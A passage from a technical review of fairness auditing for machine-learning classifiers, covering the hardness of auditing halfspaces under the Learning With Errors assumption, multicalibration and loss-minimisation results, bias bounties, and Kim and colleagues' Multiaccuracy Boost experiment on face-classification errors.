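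Groups of other sizes require halfspaces with other thresholds, and Hsu and colleagues proved that auditing these is hard even when the data follow a bell curve. No polynomial-time auditor is guaranteed to find a group whose violation is any fixed fraction of the largest one, or even a fraction that shrinks polynomially as d grows. Deciding whether a harmed group exists, without identifying one, is also hard. Both results assume that the Learning With Errors problem is intractable.

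### Learning With Errors

A secret list contains d whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each example consists of a random list of the same kind and one extra number. In one version of the data, the products of matching entries in the two lists are added together with a small random error, and the extra number is the remainder when this sum is divided by q. In the other version, the extra number is random. The task is to tell which version the examples come from.

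Without the random errors, Gaussian elimination solves Learning With Errors, just as it solves the parity problem without noise. The two problems are closely related because a parity is a sum modulo 2. The assumption is that no algorithm running in time about 2^(d^a), for any a below 1, can do noticeably better than guessing when the errors are of size about √d and the modulus q is at most polynomial in d.

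The evidence for the assumption is indirect but substantial. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* cites proofs that an efficient solution would also approximately solve the problem of finding the shortest step between points of a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The fastest known algorithms for this lattice problem take time exponential in the number of dimensions.

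The hardness proofs turn examples from a variant of Learning With Errors into an auditing problem. In this variant, the random vectors follow a normal distribution and the secret is a direction in space. Space is divided into thin parallel bands perpendicular to this direction, and the classifier accepts people in every other band and rejects the rest, apart from a little noise near the edges. In the version with random numbers, the classifier decides by coin flip, so every halfspace has an acceptance rate of exactly 50%.

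When the bands exist, some halfspaces have a slightly different acceptance rate. Suppose each band is 0.05 standard deviations wide and an acceptance band begins at the centre. On the positive side, each acceptance band lies slightly closer to the centre than the rejection band after it, where the bell curve is higher. Leaving noise aside, the acceptance rate is about 51% on that side and about 49% on the other. The group is easy to state because it is everyone on one side of a flat boundary. But any auditor that could efficiently tell whether a group with a rate of 51% exists could also tell the two versions of the data apart, and so solve Learning With Errors.

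Hsu and colleagues' proof did not cover this halfspace. They compared two halfspaces that face each other and overlap only within one acceptance band, and showed that at least one of them must have a violation. At least one of the two boundaries misses the centre, so the proof does not establish a violation for homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundaries pass through the centre. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness*, published in April 2026, uses Fourier analysis to break the alternating bands into waves and shows that the halfspace through the centre has a violation large enough for the argument. Auditing is therefore hard even for homogeneous halfspaces, the class that the approximation scheme handles.

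Recent attacks on lattice problems do not break the assumption. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose algebraic regularities make encryption more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up depends on this structure. The halfspace proofs use the unstructured problem, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improved quantum or classical attack on it.

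*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives an algorithm for the unstructured problem. For certain sizes of the error and of q, it takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, where n is the length of the secret list. This is too slow to contradict the assumption, because n/ln ln n eventually exceeds n^a for every a below 1.

### Fixed and shrinking tolerances

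The approximation scheme and the 2026 hardness result concern the same groups and the same bell curve, but they are compatible because they cover different tolerances ε. The scheme works for any ε that stays fixed as the number of features d grows, whereas the hardness result applies when ε shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d). At such tolerances, the exponent in the scheme's running time, d^poly(1/ε), grows with d, so the scheme no longer runs in polynomial time.

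The violations in the proofs also shrink as the number of features grows, because the proofs use thinner bands. The largest deviation eventually falls below any tolerance fixed in advance. In the example with bands, it is about 0.01. A scheme with ε = 0.1 only has to come within 0.2 of the largest deviation, so it can return any halfspace and still meet its guarantee.

In practice, an auditor would usually want a tolerance below 1/√(ln d), where the problem is hard. This threshold is about 0.47 for 100 features and 0.27 for a million, far above a tolerance such as 0.01. The hardness result also shows that the time any algorithm needs rises steeply as ε falls, so the scheme's high exponent comes at least partly from the problem itself. However, the proofs leave constants unspecified and describe what happens as d grows without limit, so they cannot be used to estimate how long an audit with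 100 features would take.

Asymptotic results about algorithms can be equally remote from practice. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. Many published lower bounds relied on this conjecture, but the halfspace results do not. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

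Hsu and colleagues knew of no method that brings the error below a constant for halfspaces with arbitrary thresholds, even on Gaussian data. The proved lower bounds are about the same as for homogeneous halfspaces, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness* leaves open whether arbitrary thresholds make the problem harder. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that conjunctions might be easier than halfspaces on well-behaved data because they can express less, and conjunctions are the more natural way to describe a group of people.

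### What practical heuristics can establish

Kearns and colleagues leave open the possibility that auditing can work in practice. Boosting, logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks routinely produce accurate classifiers for problems that are intractable in the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds separately for each distribution, so a heuristic that learns well on a particular dataset also audits well there. The population on which every efficient auditor fails may be very different from the one being audited, and ordinary training would probably not produce a classifier that accepts people in thin alternating bands along a hidden direction.

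Kearns and colleagues tested this on Communities and Crime, a dataset about crime rates, with 18 protected attributes. The groups were halfspaces, meaning all those that a linear threshold on the attributes can define. Using fast regression methods in place of the ideal auditor, they trained classifiers that had roughly equal false positive rates across groups and still made useful predictions. Hsu and colleagues object that regression is not guaranteed, even in principle, to find the worst halfspace. A classifier trained against such an auditor could still treat a group badly if the regression missed it.

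The objection does not weaken a positive finding. Once a heuristic has proposed a group, the auditor can measure the violation on fresh examples, regardless of how the heuristic found it. But a heuristic's failure to find a group does not show that none exists. On the parity data, a linear regression would return weights close to zero, just as it would if the errors were random. The auditor could rely on the failure only if it knew that the heuristic had solved the learning problem on this dataset. To know that, it would have to know how well the best rule in the class predicts the errors, which is what it was trying to find out. A developer acting in bad faith could in principle exploit this, so a failed search is least reassuring when the auditor has reason to distrust the developer.

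An auditor can write the search for a harmed group as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and run it through commercial software. Hsu and colleagues warn against treating a report that no solution exists as proof that the classifier is fair. The software gets some of its speed from rounded arithmetic and complicated shortcuts for discarding possibilities, and either can make it miss a solution. In 2024, producing reports that others could verify, without losing too much speed, was still a research problem.

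A failed search counts as evidence when the search method has a guarantee that applies to the data. The approximation scheme for homogeneous halfspaces has a guarantee only for features that follow the bell curve, which real features may not. Hsu and colleagues point to tests, developed by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan and by Gollakota and colleagues in 2023, that check whether a dataset has the properties that such algorithms rely on. If the data pass these tests and the scheme finds no large violation, the auditor can certify that no homogeneous halfspace has one, up to the scheme's tolerance.

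## What a passed audit certifies and what training already removes

Anyone who finds a pattern in a classifier's residuals can use it to correct the predictions and lower the loss. Training also lowers the loss, so thorough training should already have removed the patterns that are easiest to find. We can use this link to interpret a passed audit and to predict where auditors should still find errors.

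### Each pattern found lowers the loss

The squared loss of a classifier f is L(f) = E[(f(x) − y(x))²]. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for a classifier that outputs one half for everyone. Suppose a rule c, with values between −1 and 1, has correlation β with the residual:

β = E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))].

If β is positive, the predictions tend to be too high where c is positive, so the correction subtracts βc. For the corrected classifier g(x) = f(x) − βc(x), multiplying out the square gives

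L(g) = L(f) − 2β · E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] + β² · E[c(x)²] = L(f) − 2β² + β² · E[c(x)²].

Because c(x)² is never more than 1, L(g) ≤ L(f) − β². Some values of g may fall below 0 or above 1, and replacing them with 0 or 1 respectively brings them closer to the true label, which can only lower the loss further. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that essentially all earlier procedures for building multicalibrated predictors rely on this lemma.

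In the race-and-sex example with coin-flip labels, the classifier has a loss of 0.5, and the rule "is black and male" has β = 1/8. Subtracting 1/8 from the predictions for black men lowers the loss by 0.027, more than the guaranteed 1/64 (about 0.016). Subtracting the group's average residual of 1/2 instead lowers the loss by 0.0625. In general, subtracting the average residual r from the predictions for a group with share γ lowers the loss by γr².

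### Why audit-and-correct procedures stop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and later Kim and colleagues, built procedures that audit a classifier, correct it with the rule they find, and audit it again. By the lemma, each correction that responds to a correlation above α lowers the loss by more than α². The loss cannot fall below 0, so the number of such corrections is less than L(f)/α². A classifier with a loss of 0.15 needs fewer than 1,500 corrections at α = 0.01, however many features or rules there are.

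The procedure stops when the learning algorithm returns no rule with correlation above α. If the algorithm is a reliable weak agnostic learner for the test class C, the final classifier is multiaccurate over C, up to the learner's margin. A heuristic learner gives no such guarantee. On the parity data, for example, a linear learner would stop in the first round.

Developers can also stop when the loss no longer falls. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, analysed a procedure of this type, in which each round receives the previous round's predictions as an extra feature. What stopping guarantees depends on the corrections that the learner could have made:

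- If it could add any multiple of any rule in the class, the final predictor is multiaccurate.
- If it could also limit a correction to inputs whose current prediction falls in a chosen interval, the final predictor is multicalibrated once its outputs have been rounded.

The larger set of corrections gives the stronger guarantee, but learning from it takes more examples.

### Large networks and smaller auditors

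The lemma applies to ordinary training when the corrected classifier belongs to the family of models the developer is choosing from. Neural networks nearly satisfy this condition, because joining two networks produces another, slightly larger network. Błasiok and colleagues used this to prove that, for most network sizes, a network that minimises the loss leaves almost no error for much smaller networks to find.

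Suppose f is a network with n nodes, and its loss is within ε of the lowest that any n-node network can reach. The auditor's rule c is a network with k nodes and may use f's output as an input. If c has correlation β with the residual, a network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute the corrected classifier. The two extra nodes keep its output between 0 and 1. By the lemma, its loss is lower than f's by at least β². Writing OPT(n) for the lowest loss of any n-node network,

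β² ≤ OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2) + ε.

A large β is therefore possible only at sizes n where k + 2 extra nodes would lower the best achievable loss, OPT(n), a lot. Few sizes qualify, because OPT(n) lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as n grows. In a sequence of sizes spaced k + 2 apart, OPT(n) can drop by more than α from one size to the next at most 1/α times. There are k + 2 such sequences, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes allow a drop that large. At all other sizes, no k-node rule has a correlation above √(α + ε).

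For auditors with 98 nodes and a tolerance of 0.01, α is 0.0001 and there may still be as many as a million exceptional sizes. The theorem then guarantees nothing to a developer limited to networks of fewer than a million nodes. If a developer picks a size at random between 1 and 100 million nodes, the chance that it is an exception is at most 1%. Błasiok and colleagues also showed that adding a small penalty for size to the loss avoids every exception.

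They proved that exceptions do occur for a simpler family of models, which can use only a limited number of yes-or-no attributes. If the label is the majority vote of many attributes, a model that omits some of them makes errors that correlate with the majority vote of the omitted ones. An auditor who looks at those few omitted attributes can find the pattern, even though the model is the best of its size.

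The theorem assumes unlimited training data and enough computation to get close to the lowest loss a network of its size can reach. It doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the method developers use, which adjusts the weights in small steps. Błasiok and colleagues call their model "highly unrealistic" and warn readers not to conclude that training alone produces fairness. The theorem also covers only groups that a small network could identify from the model's inputs, and its guarantee is weak for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population and has an average residual of 0.3 adds only 0.0009 to the loss, so training could stop within 0.001 of the optimum and leave that error in place.

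A narrower result requires weaker assumptions about training. Most neural network classifiers end with a layer that computes a weighted sum of features φ₁(x), φ₂(x), … and converts it into a probability. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the derivative with respect to the weight of feature j is E[φⱼ(x) · (f(x) − y(x))]. At the minimum every derivative is zero, so no weighted sum of these features correlates with the residual. Błasiok and colleagues credit this observation to Kim and colleagues. So if the developer fitted the last layer fully and without a penalty on the weights, a linear auditor that uses the network's final features will find no pattern in the residual on the data used to fit that layer. To find one, the auditor needs new data or a different representation.

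### Where auditors should still find errors

These results suggest that an auditor much weaker than a well-trained model should find almost no pattern in the model's residuals on the population that supplied the training data. If a weak auditor easily finds a pattern, the population may have changed since training, or the developer may have fitted the model poorly or chosen too simple a family of models. The model may also have overfitted a small training set, or the auditor may have information the model lacked, such as a patient's age recorded alongside a scan.

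The prediction is about residuals, and error rates can behave differently. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 for every dim photograph, and 60% of dim photographs have label 1. The average residual is 0, but the model's decision is wrong for 40% of them. If it is wrong for only 5% of bright photographs, an auditor who compares error rates will find the dim ones at once. Yet the output of 0.6 already reflects how hard the dim photographs are to classify. By Gollakota and colleagues' equivalence, a weaker auditor cannot improve on a suitably multicalibrated model's own loss estimates. A thoroughly trained model can therefore still have easily found groups with high error rates when its outputs for those groups are uncertain.

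### Tests on predefined groups

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether training alone produces multicalibrated models. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. In the image datasets, models predicted hair colour from about 200,000 photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and the presence of tumours from about 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue (Camelyon17). Hansen and colleagues used recorded attributes to define between 10 and 20 overlapping groups in each dataset, such as "black women" in census data or comments that mention a religion.

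They measured calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, in the group where it was largest. A value of 0.07 means predictions in that group are off by about seven percentage points. They compared training alone with training followed by one of two multicalibration algorithms, and with older corrections such as isotonic regression, which converts a model's score into a probability through a rising curve without using group membership. The table gives the worst-group error for four models, using the better of the two multicalibration algorithms.

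| Dataset and model | Training alone | With multicalibration | With isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, small neural network | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within the groups. For the small neural network in the table, the difference between 0.086 and 0.076 is within the variation between runs. On three other tabular datasets, the algorithms improved such models by at most 0.01. Hansen and colleagues conclude that these algorithms do not help simple neural networks on tabular data, but in their results on mortgage applications, the worst-group error fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression.

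Naive Bayes, support vector machines and single decision trees improved much more, usually by at least 0.05. This fits the prediction, because these models estimate probabilities poorly even for the population as a whole. Isotonic regression often did nearly as well as multicalibration. Much of these models' error therefore came from scores that were distorted overall and had little to do with groups.

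Large image and text models had more error to correct. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The largest relative gain was for a vision transformer, a type of large image model, on the tissue images, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. A changed population is unlikely to explain that initial error, because Hansen and colleagues shuffled the dataset's original training and test sets together. They suggest that the parts of these networks did not capture the groups well enough. Overfitting may also explain it, since they expected the networks to be almost perfectly calibrated on their training examples and therefore set aside other examples for the correction.

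In the text model for toxic comments, isotonic regression did better than multicalibration, so a correction that ignored groups was enough. In the one for product reviews, isotonic regression removed only about a third as much error as multicalibration, which suggests that part of the error depended on the group. Removing that part lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

These tests cannot rule out errors that a wider search would have found. Each group made up at least 0.5% of its dataset, and Hansen and colleagues deliberately left out artificial groups such as the set of all misclassified inputs. They repeated the tabular experiments with a second list of groups and reached much the same conclusions, but that list also came from recorded attributes. A model could be well calibrated for men, women and every age band and still err on photographs with a particular background. Hansen and colleagues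 leave open whether correcting a model for a richer class, such as all halfspaces, would also help the groups that people care about.

A follow-up, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), found larger errors after training. Jin, Ngo and colleagues corrected models using small decision trees that split on the model's output and on group membership. They also tried a single linear model designed only for multiaccuracy. The table shows the worst-group calibration error for four of their six tasks.

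| Task | Training alone | Linear correction | Tree correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of skin lesion, from images | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Age, from face images | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Income above $50,000, from census data | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 |

The linear correction alone removed between 40% and 67% of the worst-group error on these tasks, which means that much of the error left after training was simple. Jin and colleagues conclude that training is often not enough. Their results are still compatible with the theorem because the original models were far from its ideal. The skin-lesion model had a squared loss of 0.226, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by outputting one half for every image, and the income model was linear. The corrections also used recorded information that the image models did not receive, such as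 the position of a lesion on the body.

Jin and colleagues also applied the tree correction a second time. The second round changed the squared loss on test data by at most 0.002 on any task, and it slightly increased the loss on skin lesions. The first round had already removed nearly all the error that this auditor could find.

### Searches without predefined groups

MCGrad, the Meta system described earlier, needs no list of groups. Tax and colleagues tested it on 11 public datasets, using logistic regression as the original model. They measured miscalibration over a large set of groups formed by combining features. MCGrad reduced it by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. On short lists of predefined groups, MCGrad did about as well as the method of Jin and colleagues (a 54% reduction against 51%), although only their method was given the lists.

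The reduction ranged from 3% on the medical-visits data, with 11,000 people, to 93% on an employment dataset with 3.2 million. Part of this difference comes from the measure, which expresses miscalibration in units of sampling noise, so the same flaw scores higher on a larger dataset. On the small datasets there was little evidence of miscalibration to begin with. The large reductions do not contradict the theorem, because the auditor was stronger than the model. The auditor's decision trees can combine features, whereas the model's logistic regression can only add up their effects.

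Results from deployed systems are a harder test of the prediction. In the 27 live experiments described earlier, the original models were large collections of decision trees, yet small trees still produced useful corrections in 24 of the experiments. On another Meta platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. It lowered the logarithmic loss, a standard measure of probability forecasts, for 89% of them. The median reduction was only 1.4%, so most of the models had little error left for an auditor to find, but for a tenth of them the reduction was at least 26.5%.

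MCGrad made a few models worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these and found that most of the failures came from mistakes in setting up the data. In some cases, the training and test sets clearly came from different populations, and a correction learned on one population can make predictions worse on another.

### Limiting the adversary during training

A developer can train a model and an auditor against each other instead of auditing the finished model. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* to help groups the developer cannot identify because the data do not record race or sex. The auditor, which they call an adversary, receives each example's features and true label and gives more weight to regions where the model's loss is high. The model then trains on the reweighted examples, and these two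 steps repeat.

A more complex adversary can pick out narrower regions, but it may also single out a few outliers with wrong labels. Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary, although the model was a network with two hidden layers. They attribute this to the small size of their three datasets, which covered income, law school admissions and reoffending. An earlier method, distributionally robust optimisation, protects every set of examples above a minimum size, whether or not a rule can describe it, so it risks concentrating on noise.

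Ranking accuracy for the worst-off protected group was higher with the linear adversary than with competing methods on all three datasets, and overall ranking accuracy also improved on two. The benefits shrank when the labels were noisy, so limiting the adversary did not fully solve the outlier problem.

A linear adversary can help a more complex model for two reasons. This adversary is given the true label, so it can pick out regions such as "people in this postcode who did repay", which nobody could identify before the outcome. The training objective also gives extra weight to examples with high losses, whereas the theorem concerns models that minimise the average loss.

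### Paying people to find errors

A developer can also open the search to anyone. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes rewarding outsiders who find groups on which a model does badly, as software companies reward people who report security flaws. A participant submits a rule that identifies a group and a second model that does better on that group. Both can be as complex as the participant likes. The organiser checks the improvement on held-out data and, if it holds, uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else.

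Requiring a better model separates errors that someone can fix from inputs that are simply hard, such as photographs of partly covered faces. It also limits the number of successful submissions. If the submitted group makes up a share μ of the population and the new model lowers the group's error rate by Δ, the overall error rate falls by μΔ. Suppose the organiser accepts only groups that make up at least 5% of the population and improvements of at least ten percentage points. Each accepted submission then lowers the overall error rate by at least half a percentage point, so a model with a 20% starting error rate can have at most 40 accepted submissions. Globus-Harris and colleagues also designed the updates so that later submissions cannot do much harm to a group that an earlier one has helped.

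The process ends either with a model that makes the best possible predictions from the available features or with one that the participants cannot improve, and the organiser cannot tell which. On the parity data, a thousand participants who all used decision trees and linear models would find nothing to submit. A bounty is a stronger test than one automated search if it attracts people with varied methods and knowledge.

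The organiser can check submissions only on the population the held-out data was drawn from. A bounty will miss errors on people whom the developer failed to sample, and it cannot fix errors caused by missing features. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that the developer collect better data about a group if its error rate stays high despite many attempts to lower it.

### Why stronger auditors can require larger predictors

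A predictor may have to be more complex to pass a stricter audit. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies this by giving the auditor a different task. The auditor sees a person's features and an outcome, such as whether a patient survived for five years. The outcome is either real or drawn by a computer using the predictor's probability. The predictor passes if no auditor in a given class can tell the two cases apart by more than a margin ε.

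This test is closely related to multiaccuracy. Suppose the auditor answers A(x, y), which is 0 or 1, on seeing features x and outcome y. The outcome affects the answer only through the difference c(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), which is −1, 0 or 1. If the real and simulated outcomes are equally common among people with the same features, the auditor has no advantage. Otherwise its advantage, the difference in how often it answers 1 in the two cases, is the absolute value of

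E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))],

which is the quantity in the multiaccuracy condition. If the auditor also sees the predicted probability for each person, the test corresponds to multicalibration.

A predictor can pass an audit even if its probabilities are not the true ones. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, half of all people are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient method can tell them apart. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half is wrong about every individual, yet it passes an audit by any efficient auditor.

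If each auditor is a circuit of size s and sees at most the outcomes and predictions for sampled people, there is always a predictor of size about s/ε² that passes. The bound has this form because, by the β² lemma, about 1/ε² corrections are enough, and each adds a component of size s. With s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the size is about 100,000, ignoring constants. The bound does not depend on how complicated the real process behind the outcomes is.

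The predictor grows much faster if the auditor can also ask for predictions about people outside the sample. For example, a medical board might ask how a patient's predicted survival would change if the patient were five years older. Correcting the predictor after such a test requires repeating the auditor's questions, so the new predictor contains several copies of the old one. With two questions per test, its size at least doubles in each round, so 100 rounds multiply it by at least 10^30. The general bound on its size is s · q^(O(1/ε²)), where q is the number of questions per test.

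A better construction cannot avoid all of this growth. Dwork and colleagues proved, under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, that no predictor whose size is polynomial in s and 1/ε can always satisfy auditors that may ask such questions or read the predictor's code. Some predictors that pass when the auditor sees only their past predictions would therefore fail if the auditor could also ask questions. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that when courts use risk scores, auditors should be able to query the algorithm and not just see its past predictions.

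## The face experiment behind the claim that errors are simple

Kim and colleagues' claim that errors are usually easy to identify rests mainly on an experiment with photographs of faces. They trained a network that reproduced a disparity recently found in commercial products, and tested whether a simple auditor could find and correct it.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. In two existing benchmarks, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well on them and still fail on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers grouped these types into lighter and darker.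 In the resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), each combination of sex and skin tone makes up between 21% and 30% of the people. The table shows the programs' error rates in April and May 2017.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Dark-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Light-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
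| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The largest gap in error rate between dark-skinned women and light-skinned men was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. Dark-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but more than 60% of each program's errors.

Differences in picture quality between the parliaments did not fully explain the gap. Among the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting, Microsoft's program made errors only on dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that darker skin might not itself be the cause, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

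These results are out of date. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues retested Microsoft's program for *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), and it erred on only 4.1% of the dark-skinned women in PPB. They suggest that companies may have since used PPB for training. A network that they trained without PPB still erred on 19.6% of these women. According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, by the advocacy group Algorithmic Justice League, IBM has stopped making facial analysis software and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023. The League no longer distributes PPB because European privacy law now protects many of the portraits.

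### The network and its auditor

Buolamwini and Gebru chose their groups in advance and labelled every portrait by hand. Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could find the same weakness without labels for skin tone or race. They trained a network to classify gender on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and it was right on 98.4% of the test images.

They then audited the network on two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. LFW+a is a set of celebrity photographs, and they used 6,880 of its images for testing. They split PPB into 855 images for the audit and 415 for testing. The network's error rate was 1.6% on CelebA, 5.4% on LFW+a and 9.9% on PPB.

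A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from that list, first processed each image. It was also trained on CelebA. The auditor applied ridge regression to the list instead of the pixels, so its rules were weighted sums of the numbers.

Kim and colleagues call the auditor "blind" because race and gender were not among its inputs. But the true label in this task is the person's gender, so the auditor used gender to compute the errors on the audit images. It lacked gender only for new images, and it never had skin tone or race.

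For faces, the auditor fitted the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the prediction, a variant of the residual. If the true label is 0, this derivative is 1/(1 − f(x)), which is 1.1 for a confident, correct prediction of 0.1, 2.5 for 0.6, and 10 for 0.9. The regression therefore concentrates on confident mistakes. Kim and colleagues smoothed values above 10 so that a few outliers could not dominate. They proved that, if the auditor can learn this derivative well, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

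### Multiaccuracy Boost step by step

The procedure that audits and corrects the network is called Multiaccuracy Boost. It needs the network's outputs but not its internal weights:

1. Divide the inputs into those that the original classifier scores at or below one half and those that it scores above. This division stays fixed.
2. Fit a rule h to the current errors on the whole population, and another on each of the two parts, using fresh examples.
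3. Measure how strongly each rule correlates with the residual, and keep the strongest.
4. If its correlation is at most α, stop and return the current classifier.
5. Otherwise, correct the predictions on the set where the rule was strongest and go back to step 2.

The correction multiplies the odds of label 1, f(x)/(1 − f(x)), by e^(−ηh(x)), where η sets the step size. The output doesn't change where h(x) = 0. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 for an image, so the odds are 4. If h(x) = 1 and η = 1, the odds fall to 1.47 and the output to 0.60. A second correction of the same size lowers the output to 0.35, which reverses the decision.

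Each correction lowers the cross-entropy loss, much as in the lemma for squared loss, so the procedure must stop. It took seven rounds on LFW+a and five on PPB.

Multiplying the odds adds to their logarithm, and a sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. So unless the procedure clips the rules' values, all its rounds together add a single weighted sum of the representation's coordinates to the network's log-odds in each of the two parts. Any pattern the auditor corrected in the face data was simple in this sense.

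### The "do no harm" theorem

Kim and colleagues also proved that the procedure cannot greatly damage a group on which the classifier was already accurate. Suppose a group S makes up at least a share γ of the population, and the auditor tests the rule that marks S and the negative of that rule. If α ≤ βγ, then

error of the new classifier on S ≤ 3 × (error of the original classifier on S) + 4β.

The proof considers the two parts of the population separately. Of the members of S whom the original classifier put in category 1, a fraction τ were mistakes, with true label 0. The others have true label 1, so if the new classifier wrongly moves one of them to category 0, its prediction for that member is at least 1/2 below the label. Only the members with true label 0 can offset these gaps in the average. Since the new classifier has passed the audit, the new mistakes can amount to at most 2τ plus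 a term that depends on β. The τ old mistakes may remain, and adding them gives the factor of 3.

The bound is loose for small groups. With α = 0.01, a group with half of the population has β = 0.02, so its error can rise from 1% to as much as 11%. For a group with 4% of the population or less, 4β is at least 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and write that they "do not expect any increase to occur".

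### Results on the two face collections

For comparison, Kim and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the network on the audit images, which requires access to the network's weights. The table lists error rates on the PPB test images.

| PPB | Original network | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
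| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The percentages correspond to small numbers of people. The test images included about 88 dark-skinned women. The original network misclassified 35 of them, the network corrected by Multiaccuracy Boost misclassified 11, and the retrained network misclassified 6. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 30% to 50% before the correction and from 7% to 21% after it, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement. The advantage of retraining over Multiaccuracy Boost is much less certain because it is a difference of only five women.

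When Kim and colleagues reduced the number of audit images, Multiaccuracy Boost overtook retraining, both overall and on the groups with the highest initial error. Its regression on a short list of numbers has fewer parameters to estimate than the two retrained layers of the network.

On LFW+a the gains were smaller:

| LFW+a | Original network | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
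| Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Other women | 23.4% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Black men | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Other men | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| All women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| All men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

The published LFW+a results appear to contain two errors. Kim and colleagues give the share of black men as 18.8% and that of non-black women as 2.7%, although black people of both sexes make up only 4.9% of the images. Swapping the two figures makes the totals agree. They also give the overall error after Multiaccuracy Boost as 4.1%, which cannot be right because it is lower than both the error for black people (6.0%) and the error for everyone else (4.9%). Weighting the error rates for women and men by their shares gives 4.9%.

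With this correction, overall error on LFW+a fell only from 5.4% to 4.9%. The corrected classifier made about 170 fewer errors on women but about 135 more on men, who make up 79% of the images. With the same error rates for each group, overall error on a collection with equal numbers of men and women would have fallen from 11.9% to about 7.3%.

The error rate for men more than quadrupled, although Kim and colleagues expected no increase. The theorem permits such an increase; at α = 0.01, for example, the error rate for men could reach 7.2%.

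### Which representation the auditor used

Kim and colleagues repeated the audits with two other representations, taken from the last and second-to-last layers of the network itself. They had thought these layers could plausibly preserve the information relevant to gender better, but concluded that the autoencoder worked best. Their explanation is that an autoencoder must preserve enough information to reconstruct the whole image, including skin colour, whereas a network trained to classify gender may discard whatever did not help on CelebA.

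| Error after correction | Autoencoder | Last layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPB, everyone | 3.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 12.5% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| LFW+a, women | 11.3% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| LFW+a, men | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

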